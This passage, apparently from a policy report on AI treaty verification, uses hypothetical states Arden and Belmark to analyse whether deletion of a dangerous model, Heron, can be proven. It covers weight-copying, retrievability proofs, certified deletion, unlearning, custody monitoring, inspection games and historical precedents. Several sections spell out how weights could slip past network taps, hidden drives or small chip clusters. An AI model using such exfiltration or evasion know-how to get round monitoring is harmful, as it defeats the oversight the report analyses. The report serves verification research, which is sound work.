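But the test would give the same result if Heron had never been on the server. Belmark could offer machines that never ran Heron for wiping and leave out the ones that did. Arden needs other evidence, such as deployment records, to know which machines to test. And since Belmark could have copied the weights to another device beforehand, a successful wipe of every listed machine would not show that it had deleted the model.

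The result also goes out of date quickly, because Belmark could load Heron back onto the server in eight seconds over a 400-gigabit link. It would last longer if the verifier controlled what went into the memory after the erasure, as Perito and Tsudik originally intended. Arden could let Belmark load only an approved model whose hash had already been published, and use network taps to check that nothing else arrived. The server would then stay free of Heron as long as the taps worked and nobody plugged in a drive.

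## Showing that no copy of a model remains

Wiping a machine can show that Heron is no longer on it. Claim E also requires that Belmark has no copy anywhere else, which Arden cannot establish by testing the machines it knows about or by questioning Belmark.

### The copying argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Weights are ordinary data. Belmark can copy them to a spare drive, and the original file stays exactly as it was.
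2. Belmark then deletes Heron from every machine that Arden knows about. Apart from the spare drive, it now has only what an honest Belmark would have.
3. Arden can ask for logs, signed statements and proofs of erasure. Belmark can leave the drive unplugged and respond just as an honest deleter would.
4. Arden therefore receives the same replies in both cases, and cannot learn from them whether the drive exists.

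Because P(replies | no copy) = P(replies | hidden copy), the replies do not change Arden's estimate under Bayes' rule. If Arden initially thought there was a 10% chance that Belmark had made a copy in advance, its estimate will still be 10% after a thousand perfect replies. Even the imperfect search for a covert training run, described earlier, reduced 10% to about 3%. The replies can expose Belmark if it carelessly left Heron on a listed server, but not if it hid a copy in advance.

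Cryptographers assume that a certificate of deletion for ordinary data can show at most that the recipient deleted one copy, as *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) explains. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at MIRI, applies the point to treaties. He argues that once other states know a model exists, a government may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy, even if it has.

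The argument assumes that copying leaves no trace and that keeping a copy uses up nothing Arden can measure. Neither assumption always holds. Copying leaves no trace in the file, but the data has to travel over a cable or onto a drive, and a verifier who was watching at the time might have noticed. The wipes show that keeping a copy within one server does use up something Arden can measure, although keeping one on a drive in a drawer does not.

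Finally, the argument covers only evidence that Belmark controls. An engineer who made the copy could tell Arden about it, or a spy could find the drive, and either could prove that Belmark had cheated. If nobody comes forward, that is only weak evidence of deletion, because a single trusted person could have made the copy.

### How little space a copy takes

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, takes up

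10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. That fits on one solid-state drive, and a 400-gigabit-per-second link could transfer it in 40 seconds. Barnett puts the weights of the top openly available models at around 1 terabyte, and Heron needs 400 gigabytes. Storing each weight in 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality, would reduce the trillion-weight model to 500 gigabytes and Heron to 100.

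The methods for finding hidden chips are little use for finding something this small. An unplugged drive draws no power, gives off no heat and needs no technicians. Customs records cannot help either, because people buy millions of identical drives to store other things. Random checks are unlikely to find a single hidden item, and even less likely to here because Arden has no complete list of the drives in Belmark.

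### What deletion has to cover

The treaty also has to define what Belmark must delete. If the definition covers only the finished weights, Belmark could comply fully and still keep most of what made Heron dangerous.

| What could survive | Why it matters | What could help Arden find it |
|---|---|---|
| Late checkpoints | They may be almost as capable as the finished model | The training transcript |
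| Backups and caches | They may contain exact copies | Storage records and interviews with staff |
| Fine-tuned versions | They keep most of what Heron learned | Comparison of their weights with Heron's |
| Models trained on Heron's outputs | They may have learned some of its abilities | Records of how Belmark trained its later models |
| Training data and code | Belmark could train Heron again | Checks for forbidden training |

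Deleting checkpoints could be a large part of the work. If Belmark saved 1,000 of them while training Heron, their weights would fill 400 terabytes. Other copies may be in systems that the people deleting the model do not manage. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), which describes a way to remove records from a trained language model, notes that clearing the records from its own data store does not establish that they have been erased from backups, caches or checkpoints.

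If Arden obtains a suspicious model, it can check whether the model descends from Heron. *modelDNA* (2026) compares samples of two models' weights and can identify an exact copy, a version with less precise weights, a fine-tuned version or a merger of several models. It does not need an AI chip or a full download, and it reports how similar unrelated models normally are, so a user can judge whether a match is meaningful. But Arden needs access to the suspicious weights and a sample of Heron's, so some record of Heron must remain after Belmark deletes it.

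Comparing weights would not be enough to identify a new model trained on Heron's answers, because its weights could be entirely different. Models can also form chains in which each depends on the one before. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, advising companies that face orders to destroy models, warn that many models use other models' outputs as inputs, so one order may require destroying several.

Deleting the data and code would make Heron harder to rebuild, but researchers would still remember how they made it. Suppose Heron originally took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a model with the same abilities would take about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years. Belmark could then train a replacement without exceeding the treaty's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. To prevent this, the treaty would have to restrict the dangerous ability as well as Heron's weights.

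### Proving that a file still exists

Belmark could much more easily prove that it had kept Heron. A proof of retrievability lets the holder of a file show repeatedly that it still has the file, without sending all of it. One version works like this:

1. The holder divides the file into blocks and adds redundant ones, so that any 90% of the blocks are enough to rebuild the whole file.
2. It publishes a fingerprint of the full set, in a form that lets anyone check whether a block belongs to it.
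3. The verifier later asks for some blocks at random.
4. The holder returns them, or gives a cryptographic proof that it has them without revealing their contents.

If the holder had lost more than 10% of the blocks, it would have less than a 1 in 37,000 chance of answering 100 random requests correctly. The verifier can repeat the test every month for decades.

A proposal posted online in August 2026 suggested using such proofs for AI models that companies have retired. Anthropic had promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists, but outsiders had no way to check. Under the proposal, a company would regularly publish a short proof that it still held the file it registered when it retired the model. The aim is partly to give future AI models a reason to trust such promises. Storing a model for 30 years, including spare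 copies, would cost about $10,000, which the proposal puts at well under 0.1% of the cost of training.

The proofs would not show that the file was the model. A company could register and keep a file full of zeros, so the proposal relies on an outside auditor to check the file at the start. Alternatively, the company could register the fingerprint when it first released the model, and auditors could later link the fingerprint to the model.

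No similar test can show that Belmark has deleted Heron. If Belmark returns the right blocks, it must have the file or access to somebody who does. If it returns nothing, it may have deleted the file or may be refusing to answer, since anyone can fail a test on purpose.

### Destroying the key

One apparent way around the copying argument is to encrypt the weights and later destroy the key. This would make every encrypted copy useless, so Arden would not have to find them all.

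A verifier would have to be sure that no copy of the key to the encrypted weights survived. A typical key is 256 bits (32 bytes) and would fit on a slip of paper, so it is even easier to hide than the weights. Broadbent and Islam (2019) point out in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* that a copy of an encrypted file is as good as the original to anyone who has the key.

Arden could keep part of the key. If decrypting the weights requires both states' parts, Arden can destroy its own part without having to trust Belmark to destroy the other. This works only if Belmark has never had the complete key or an unencrypted copy of the weights. Chips normally need unencrypted weights to run a model, so the two states would also need hardware that decrypts the weights internally without letting Belmark copy them. Belmark trained Heron on ordinary machines before the treaty, so encrypting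 it now would not affect any copies made earlier.

### Quantum certified deletion

The copying argument does not apply to quantum information, because nobody can in general copy an unknown quantum state. Broadbent and Islam used this to design an encrypted message whose recipient can prove its deletion. They compare the message to a locked safe. A recipient who returns the safe unopened, and never had the key while holding it, can no longer read what is inside.

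The scheme uses qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits. The sender can store a bit in a qubit in two ways. Measuring the qubit in the matching way reveals the bit, while measuring it in the other way gives a random result and destroys the bit.

1. The sender encodes random bits, choosing one of the two ways at random for each qubit. The bits stored in the first way help to hide the message, and those stored in the second way serve as a test.
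2. To delete the message, the recipient measures every qubit in the second way and sends back the results.
3. The sender checks the results for the test qubits. If they are right, the recipient has almost certainly destroyed the bits needed to recover the message.

The recipient does not know which qubits are the test qubits. If it tried to preserve the message by measuring every qubit in the first way, it would have to guess the test results. With 100 test qubits and no allowance for errors, its chance of guessing them all would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. After a successful deletion, the message stays hidden even if the recipient later gets the key.

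A recipient who has the key before deleting the message could read it without disturbing the qubits, and then produce a valid certificate. The scheme therefore cannot help with Heron, because Belmark trained the model and has had readable weights in ordinary memory from the first day.

*Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, 2026) describes a scheme that lets a customer with only an ordinary computer store encrypted data on a quantum server and later verify that it was deleted. The scheme could be useful if Arden stored an encrypted backup of one of its models on Belmark's quantum computers and later wanted it deleted. Arden could also check whether Belmark had leaked the data, without destroying the stored copy. The server still has to hold the data in a quantum state, and the security depends on a mathematical problem that researchers believe even quantum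 computers cannot solve quickly.

Kalai and Raizes extend their method to fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on data without decrypting it. In principle, a server could then run a model without ever being able to read its weights. The server would need a quantum computer capable of running the whole model in encrypted form, and the owner would have to keep the readable weights off the server from the start. Even then, the method would not stop the owner from keeping a copy.

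### Verifiable unlearning

Belmark might offer to remove Heron's hacking ability instead of deleting the model. Machine unlearning methods aim to remove the influence of particular training data. The most thorough method is to retrain the model without that data. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead, but *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) notes that they are hard to verify, since checking whether the influence is gone itself requires a test.

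Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, cite work showing that training with or without a record can produce identical weights, so inspecting the new weights is not enough to show that the record was deleted. They therefore verify how the model was trained and updated. The company gives one cryptographic proof that it trained the model on a certain dataset, and another that it updated the model by an agreed method and that the deleted record is not in the new dataset. The researchers tested this on simple models, including small neural networks. Their method does not cover a company that adds the same data again under a different identifier.

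These proofs could help Arden verify that the update was correct, meaning that Belmark had made a new version of Heron by following an agreed procedure, but they would not show what had happened to the old version.

*Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes how a company could make a second version of a model, remove the data from that one, and keep answering customers with the original. To prevent this, the paper's method uses a protected area of an Intel processor to link each later answer to the updated model, so an auditor could notice if the public service switched back. But Belmark could still run the old version privately on another computer, and the protected processor would have no record of it.

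### Watching the weights from the start

The copying argument assumes that Belmark had a chance to make a copy unobserved. For a model that does not exist yet, the two states could try to remove that chance:

1. Before training begins, inspectors list every device in the cluster that can store data, and seal the building's unused connections.
2. During training, network taps record what leaves, and random checks confirm that it is what Belmark declared.
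3. No drive leaves the site unless inspectors have seen it destroyed.
4. The same rules apply at every site that later runs the model.
5. When the time comes to delete the model, inspectors supervise the wiping or destruction of all the listed storage.

Monitoring has to begin by the time training produces the first checkpoint worth stealing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests adding logs of the weights on each chip to a data centre's own records. Arden could use these logs to identify which machines had held the model. If all the controls work, no copy could have left, so Arden can conclude that none exists without searching the whole country.

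The controls would have to be very tight, because weights could leak out through the mismatches that random checks tolerate. At a site with 5,000 chips in 50 racks, where each rack sends out 100 kilobytes a second, a 1% tolerance would let up to 50 kilobytes a second leave unnoticed. A model of Heron's size would be out in about three months. With a 0.01% tolerance, it would take about 25 years, and a version compressed to a quarter of the size would take more than six, so neither could be fully copied out this way during the treaty's two-year term.

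That calculation covers only the network. Staff could carry small drives out of the facility, and a flaw in the taps could let through far more data than the checks allow. Barnett warns that logs and secure hardware might fail. A customer could also collect the model's permitted answers and train another model on them, and the taps would correctly show that only answers had left.

Custody also cannot cover the time before it began. Heron was serving customers before the treaty, and any of the engineers who moved it between servers could have made a copy. If Belmark had published the weights, there would be no hope of deleting every copy, because anyone could have downloaded them. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* treats sharing weights with even one known partner as a release that the provider cannot withdraw. If customers can use a model only through the provider's own servers, the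 provider can still cut off access.

### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, first ordered a company to delete models in 2019, in a case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes similar later orders against the photo app company Everalbum and WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. The aim was to stop companies from profiting from models built with data they had obtained or used unlawfully.

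In the Everalbum case, the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to destroy any model it had developed even partly from its users' photos and other biometric data. As evidence of the destruction, the order required a written statement from the company, sworn under penalty of perjury. The company also had to keep records for years and let officials interview any employee who agreed. The order did not require anyone to examine the company's computers or test its remaining models.

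A year later the company, by then called Paravision, submitted a report on how it had complied. The report covers the deletion in one sentence, which says the company sent its written statements on time. It also says that the technology Paravision sells was not trained on data from the app, but it describes no test of this. The report is public because a campaign group asked for it to be. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* explains that people would otherwise have had to file a freedom-of-information request.

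In Marketplace's *What does it mean to “destroy” an algorithm?* (2022), the reporter Kate Kaye was asked how the FTC enforces orders to destroy algorithms. She said, "We don't really know." She noted that companies may have copied the data across many systems, and that switching a model off is different from deleting it. In 2025 Wilf-Townsend found that no court had ruled on this remedy, so no judge had decided what evidence of deletion would be enough. The FTC may now use the remedy less, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that people see such deletions as "more extreme measures".

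A sworn statement from a company still provides some assurance. An executive who lies risks prosecution, and any employee who knows about a hidden copy could report it. The company would also have trouble selling a product based on a model it claimed to have destroyed. Arden could not rely on these pressures to the same extent. Belmark's government controls its own prosecutors, could order its officials to lie, and might want Heron for secret operations that have no customers.

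The Everalbum order also let the company keep material it needed as evidence or that another law required it to preserve, provided that it told the agency and deleted the material later. A treaty might need a similar exception, for example to keep a sample of Heron's weights for identifying copies. Each exception would give Arden another file to track.

### Iraq's unwitnessed destruction

A state that has destroyed something may also be unable to prove it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and to let international inspectors supervise their destruction. The UN's inspection commission, UNSCOM (1998), later calculated that Iraq had declared 48 operational missiles but not another 85. Iraq had declared 38,000 chemical weapons, including empty ones, but not another 46,000. It had declared no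 biological weapons.

In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had kept the weapons, but said it had secretly destroyed them the previous summer. The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that investigated the weapons programmes after the 2003 invasion, concluded that a nuclear inspection in late June 1991 had prompted the decision to destroy them. Iraq told the UN that it had wanted to remove items that would complicate and prolong the inspections.

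The inspectors then spent years trying to establish what Iraq had destroyed. Iraq told the Security Council in 1997 that it had kept no written or visual records of the destruction because it had not expected to have to prove it. The inspectors dug up fragments and compared them with Iraq's account. According to a report attached to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), they had found no remains of about 50 conventional missile warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed, and they could not account for about 500 aerial bombs because Iraq had destroyed them so thoroughly.

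Iraq's false statements made its true ones harder to believe. It said it had destroyed 15 missile warheads at Nibai on 9 July 1991, but aerial photographs from that day showed no warheads and no sign of destruction. It also said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and that the agent would have broken down long ago. But when inspectors tested mustard shells found at a former storage site, the agent was still 94–97% pure.

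Iraq and the inspectors also disagreed about who had to prove what. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that the inspectors either show that it still had banned weapons or declare that it had complied. They refused, arguing that Iraq was obliged to make a full disclosure and controlled the most important information. In January 1999 they reported that Iraq's claim to have no banned weapons was "not able to be verified". *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (UNMOVIC, 2003), a paper by the successor commission dated two weeks before the invasion, still described the quantities destroyed in 1991 as a major problem.

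The Iraq Survey Group eventually judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, although some old munitions remained. Iraq's main claim had therefore been largely true, but by acting in secret it had destroyed much of the evidence.

Belmark would be in a worse position than Iraq if it deleted Heron without witnesses. Iraq's missiles left metal fragments that inspectors could count, and chemical residues that showed what some warheads had contained. A wiped drive shows only that it no longer holds Heron, and a shredded one shows only that Belmark destroyed a drive. Belmark should therefore leave the machines untouched until Arden's inspectors arrive, keep its storage and deployment records, and let the inspectors watch the wipe. They could then confirm that it had deleted the copies on its list. To judge whether there had been others, they would still have to rely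 on the records and on what the staff told them.

The treaty also has to settle who bears the burden of proof, the question that divided Iraq and the inspectors. Belmark could never clear itself if it had to prove that no copy exists, but if Arden had to prove that one does, Belmark could safely keep a well-hidden drive. A more realistic rule would require Belmark to cooperate with a fixed list of checks and let Arden reopen the case if new evidence appeared.

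### Limiting the chips that run a model

A copy on a drive does nothing until somebody runs it. Arden might therefore accept that it cannot find every copy and try to control the chips instead. This could work on the clusters Arden knows about. If checks confirm that the chips run only approved models, Belmark cannot use Heron there without risking detection.

The difficulty is how few other chips Belmark would need. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a cluster of only a few. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the weights alone set these minimums:

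| Model | H100s at 16 bits per weight | H100s at 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Heron (400 gigabytes at 16 bits) | 5 | 2 |
| A trillion-weight model (2 terabytes at 16 bits) | 25 | 7 |

Real systems also need some memory for the text they are processing. A user who accepts slower output could run the model with fewer AI chips, or none, by using ordinary processors with enough memory.

Existing treaty proposals set limits designed to restrict training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban clusters of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for three copies of Heron at full precision. The proposal would let people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues assume that these are not dangerous enough to ban, and accept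 that nobody can prevent the use of weights already released. If Heron is too dangerous for anyone to use, Arden would need a much lower limit, which would bring small companies and university laboratories under inspection.

Chip limits would still restrict how widely Belmark could use a hidden copy. With 400 undeclared H100s, the number that could complete a forbidden training run in two years, it could run 80 copies of Heron at once. With 10,000, it could run 2,000. If the danger comes from millions of people using a model, or from thousands of copies working together, keeping hidden chips few would remove much of it. But Heron is dangerous because it can break into computer systems, and a small team running one copy on five chips might do serious damage.

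Controlling chips therefore means searching for a handful of hidden chips instead of a hidden drive, and no method for finding undeclared data centres is nearly precise enough to do that. Barnett concludes that containing a catastrophically dangerous model may be prohibitively difficult, and that it would be far easier to avoid training one. Arden can verify that Belmark has stopped using existing models on known clusters and has wiped the known copies, but it will have to tolerate some risk that another copy remains.

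## Which problems favour the party in breach

A verification problem favours the party in breach if hiding a violation is much easier than finding it, or if an honest party cannot prove that it complied. A hidden copy of Heron on a single drive meets both conditions. A government that cannot prove its compliance also has less to lose by cheating, because it expects to stay under suspicion whatever it does.

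### How likely detection must be

Arden can deter Belmark without catching every breach, as long as Belmark expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. Inspection games are mathematical models of this problem, in which an inspector with limited resources checks a party that may profit from breaking the rules and that plans around the inspections. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Chapter 51 Inspection games*, trace the subject to work on arms control in the 1960s and survey its later use in auditing and environmental surveillance.

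*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) starts with ticket inspectors in Munich. In 1997 the city's treasurer complained that the inspectors' fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. But if the inspectors had checked everybody, everybody would have bought a ticket and there would have been no fines. A passenger who cares only about money buys a ticket when the fine multiplied by the chance of a check is more than the fare. If the fine is 20 times the fare, checking slightly more than one passenger in 20 is enough to make such passengers buy tickets, so a good inspection system may catch very few people.

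For a treaty, suppose that Belmark gains G by cheating undetected and loses L if Arden detects it, both compared with complying. If the chance of detection is p, Belmark can expect cheating to be worth

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is less than zero, so cheating does not pay, if

p > G ÷ (G + L)

If the gain equals the loss, Arden needs more than a 50% chance of detecting a breach. If the gain is nine times the loss, it needs more than 90%, and if the loss is nine times the gain, anything above 10% is enough.

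Arden can therefore make up for weak detection with a heavier penalty, up to a point. Leaders who expect a lead in AI to be permanent may value it at 99 times what they would lose if caught, and Arden would then need to detect 99% of breaches. Daley warns in War on the Rocks that if a large lead is that valuable, the leading state has no incentive to accept monitoring.

The prospect of losing an agreement's benefits can deter cheating, even without a fine or a sanction. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models two countries that pause AI development. If one is caught cheating in time, it loses the benefits of the pause because its rival starts developing again. In his example, the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A country therefore gains 0.7 if its cheating succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so a 32% chance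 of detection is enough to deter it.

A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for in the example. Arden might therefore have enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable but too little to be sure that Belmark is not cheating.

*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) makes the same distinction for nuclear warheads in orbit. In one example, inspections provide only 43% assurance that a state has no more than five warheads there, but a state with five would still face a 37% risk of discovery. That risk may be enough to deter it. By the formula above, it is enough if the gain is less than about three-fifths of the loss.

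### When detection comes too late

The formula assumes that a cheat who is caught gains nothing. If Arden discovers a forbidden run after Belmark has finished it, Belmark may pay the penalty and keep the model. Cheating is then worth G − p × L, and Arden can deter it only if

p > G ÷ L

Belmark is no worse off for cheating, even if it is certain to be caught, when its gain from cheating equals its loss from being caught. If the gain is nine times the loss, Belmark comes out ahead at any detection rate.

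Inspectors therefore have a deadline. *Timely inspection and deterrence* calls it the critical time, the longest a breach can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose. Nuclear verifiers use a similar concept, break-out time, which is roughly how long a state would need to build a weapon. Harack and colleagues note that break-out time affects how often inspections are needed.

In one of Avenhaus's models, the violator's gain grows steadily until an inspector discovers the breach. If a full year of cheating is worth nine times the penalty, the inspector has to discover the breach within about 41 days to make cheating unprofitable. Operating a forbidden model would fit this pattern, because the model is useful every day. Training is different, because most of the gain comes near the end, when the model becomes capable.

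This delay helps Arden. Belmark's 5,000 chips need 58 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thorough monthly check would happen at least once before they got there. But 100,000 hidden H100s could do the same run in about three days, and a check on a random day each month would have only a 10% chance of falling during the run. Those 100,000 chips might need six months to train a model the size of GPT-6 Astra, which would give Arden about six chances to detect the run.

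Gan shows that the deadline can get shorter even if both sides comply with a pause, because they keep adding chips during it. In his example, the country in second place is six months behind. If it cheats at the start, it takes 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it waits a year before cheating, it takes 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, 5.7. A check that takes ten months to expose cheating would therefore be too slow if the country waited a year, though it would have been fast enough at the start of the pause.

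The shorter the deadline, the more monitoring the two countries need, and in Gan's example the cost of monitoring outweighs the benefits of the pause after about 19 months. Halving that cost extends the period to almost 32 months. Gan presents these figures as illustrations, and they depend on assumptions such as a doubling of computing power every six months. A treaty that also limited the number of chips would delay the point at which the cost outweighs the benefits.

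### False accusations

More checks give Arden more chances to catch a cheat, but also more chances to accuse an honest Belmark. If Arden makes 1,200 independent checks a year and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false accusation in a year is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

The chance of a false accusation over the treaty's two years is 91%. To bring the yearly chance down to 5%, Arden would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 23,000. A follow-up that cleared 99 out of 100 false alarms would lower it more, to about 1.2%, but Belmark would have to give inspectors more access for each follow-up.

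False accusations weaken deterrence because they make honesty less rewarding. Avenhaus includes them in the calculation. If an honest Belmark has a chance a of suffering a false accusation, and each one costs it F, Arden needs

p > (G + a × F) ÷ (G + L)

When the gain equals the loss, a 70% chance of a false accusation half as harmful as real exposure raises the detection rate Arden needs from 50% to 67.5%. If a false accusation is as harmful as a true one, the rate rises to 85%.

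Arden could reduce false alarms by ignoring small discrepancies, but a cheater could then keep its discrepancies small enough to be ignored. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) leave false alarms out of their main model, but note that a higher rate of false alarms makes an agreement harder to sustain, because a state may be punished even if it complies.

False alarms also give Arden a reason to stop checking. If Arden were sure that Belmark was honest, further checks could produce only false alarms, but if it stopped, Belmark could cheat without being caught. Avenhaus's solution is for the inspector to commit publicly to keep checking, at a false-alarm rate chosen so that the other party does best by complying. A treaty could do this by fixing the programme of checks in advance instead of leaving it to Arden's discretion.

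The exact dates should still be unpredictable. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on an older model in which an inspector has to spread a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods, and the other party can count the visits. If the treaty allowed three visits a year and Arden had used all three by the end of June, Belmark would know that no more were coming that year. Arden could instead announce a one in four chance of a visit every month, which would average three visits a year and mean that Belmark could be inspected in any month.

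### Refusal and missing records

If Belmark refuses an inspection, the refusal is evidence of a breach only to the extent that a cheating state would be more likely to refuse than an honest one. Suppose Arden initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Belmark is cheating, and a cheating Belmark would refuse 60% of the time. If an honest Belmark would refuse only 5% of the time, a refusal raises the probability of cheating to 57%. If an honest Belmark would refuse 30% of the time because it has secrets to protect, a refusal raises it to only 18%.

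Misjudging why a state obstructs inspections can be disastrous. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq did so because inspections could help the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein, whose personal security service was also responsible for concealing weapons programmes. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, but it no longer had any.

Arden can make a refusal more informative by offering several ways to settle the same question. If Belmark will not let inspectors into a building, it could let them check the power supply, or have a neutral team look for servers. If Belmark is honest and has a real secret to protect, it should be able to accept one of these, so refusing them all would be much more suspicious than refusing one.

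A party that fails to produce proof may be unable to do so rather than unwilling. Suppose a fire destroys Belmark's storage records. If Arden treats the loss as a breach, it may punish an accident, but if it always accepts such excuses, a cheating party can set a fire to destroy evidence. Harack and colleagues point out that proving the lack of a capability may take a lot of varied evidence, which an honest state may never have collected.

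A duty to keep records would help with both problems. The treaty could require Belmark to keep a listed set of records from the day of signing, store copies in two places, and give Arden the hashes. Records would then rarely be lost by accident, and a missing record would be grounds for extra inspections even if Arden could not prove anything worse. The duty could not fairly apply to the years before the treaty, when Belmark trained and used Heron.

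### Transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman blame the rarity of arms control mainly on a conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors who look for forbidden weapons may also learn where a base is vulnerable or how weak its owner is. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret and another monitors it. A deal that relies on inspections has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency.** The monitoring state must be likely enough to detect cheating that the other state will not risk it.
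- **Security.** Monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to use the information in an attack or an arms race than to keep the agreement.

A deal is possible if some level of access provides enough transparency without compromising security too much. If transparency requires more access than is safe, no deal can work, even if both states would be better off with one. Without this conflict, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, because the inspected state can give as much access as necessary without harm.

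Interwar arms agreements fit this pattern. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They did not limit air forces, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making warplanes and only intrusive inspections could have shown whether they had. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were.

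A large AI data centre is as hard to hide as a battleship, but like an aircraft factory it can do civilian or military work. The War on the Rocks article warns that a monitor trying to confirm the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work.

Secrecy helps a party in breach hide its violation. If the treaty keeps inspectors out of Belmark's military data centres, those are the obvious places for a forbidden training run. But Belmark would want to keep them closed even if it were complying, so Arden learns little from the lack of access, and Belmark cannot show that it has complied without letting inspectors in.

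### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban talks of the early 1960s stalled over this problem. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States had suggested 20, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew the offer, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies".

Inspections returned to the talks in December 1962 because of a misunderstanding. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy that he accepted an American offer of two to four inspections a year. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted he had mentioned eight to ten. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Dean and the Soviet deputy foreign minister had talked informally without an interpreter.

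By February 1963 the two sides were deadlocked at three inspections against seven. In April, a news report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described a compromise of about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. When negotiators met in Moscow that July, Khrushchev refused to allow any. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, by Kimball and Boese, recounts that he compared American assurances about spying to a cat promising to eat the mice in a room and leave the bacon.

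The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes an explanation for this resistance that Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, had offered a year earlier. Thompson thought Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but probably cared more about hiding the Soviet Union's "relative weakness". If Thompson was right, Khrushchev had good reason to keep inspectors out even if he planned no secret tests.

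The exact number of inspections may have mattered less than the number of unexplained tremors. Suppose, using invented figures, that seismographs left 100 tremors a year unexplained and one of them was a secret test. If inspectors chose at random, three visits would have a 3% chance of finding it and seven visits would have a 7% chance. If better seismographs reduced the unexplained tremors to ten, three visits would have a 30% chance. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued in March 1963 that advances in seismology had already made the American demand look unwarranted, although the US government still believed that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons.

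Once the negotiators left out underground tests, they took only ten days to agree on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water and needed no inspections. The nuclear powers kept testing underground for three more decades. Arden and Belmark could likewise agree to limit only training runs large enough for each side to detect from outside, but smaller runs would then be legal.

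### Checks that reveal less

Inspections can reveal less than Khrushchev feared. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. Coe and Vaynman describe how the treaty of 1987 solved this problem. A sensor at a Soviet missile factory showed whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

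Network taps that send out only hashes, and sealed facilities that release only an agreed result, apply the same idea to AI. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that they can protect secrets better than human inspectors, who remember whatever they see. Both sides can examine a program in full beforehand and make sure that it releases only the agreed answer. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a check of this kind, in which each party had data it did not want to show the others.

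Harack does not think the commercial technology behind such checks could withstand the United States or China, because its designers did not plan for such opponents. For the most sensitive secrets, he suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. A neutral organisation could also do the checking, but both states would have to trust it. Coe and Vaynman note that the United States reportedly used the UN inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence.

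Daley's more basic doubt is that even a narrow answer can reveal more than intended. A series of summary reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. Arden could combine these with satellite images and hiring data, and store everything until better AI can analyse it. Daley considers it conjecture that any system could separate proof of compliance from the secrets around it when the opponent is a state.

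Better technology alone does not solve the problem, because AI that finds forbidden runs can also find secrets. Daley expects domestic opponents of an agreement to use any remaining uncertainty to demand more access, which would expose more secrets.

Harack's case is strongest for the contents of a data centre, such as weights and customers' data, while Daley's applies mainly to patterns of activity. Belmark could limit what those patterns reveal by reporting less often. One pass-or-fail report a month would give Arden only 24 results in two years, too few to show much about a laboratory's schedule. But Arden might then learn of a breach a month late, which would be acceptable for a run that took 58 days but not for one that took three.

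### The five claims compared

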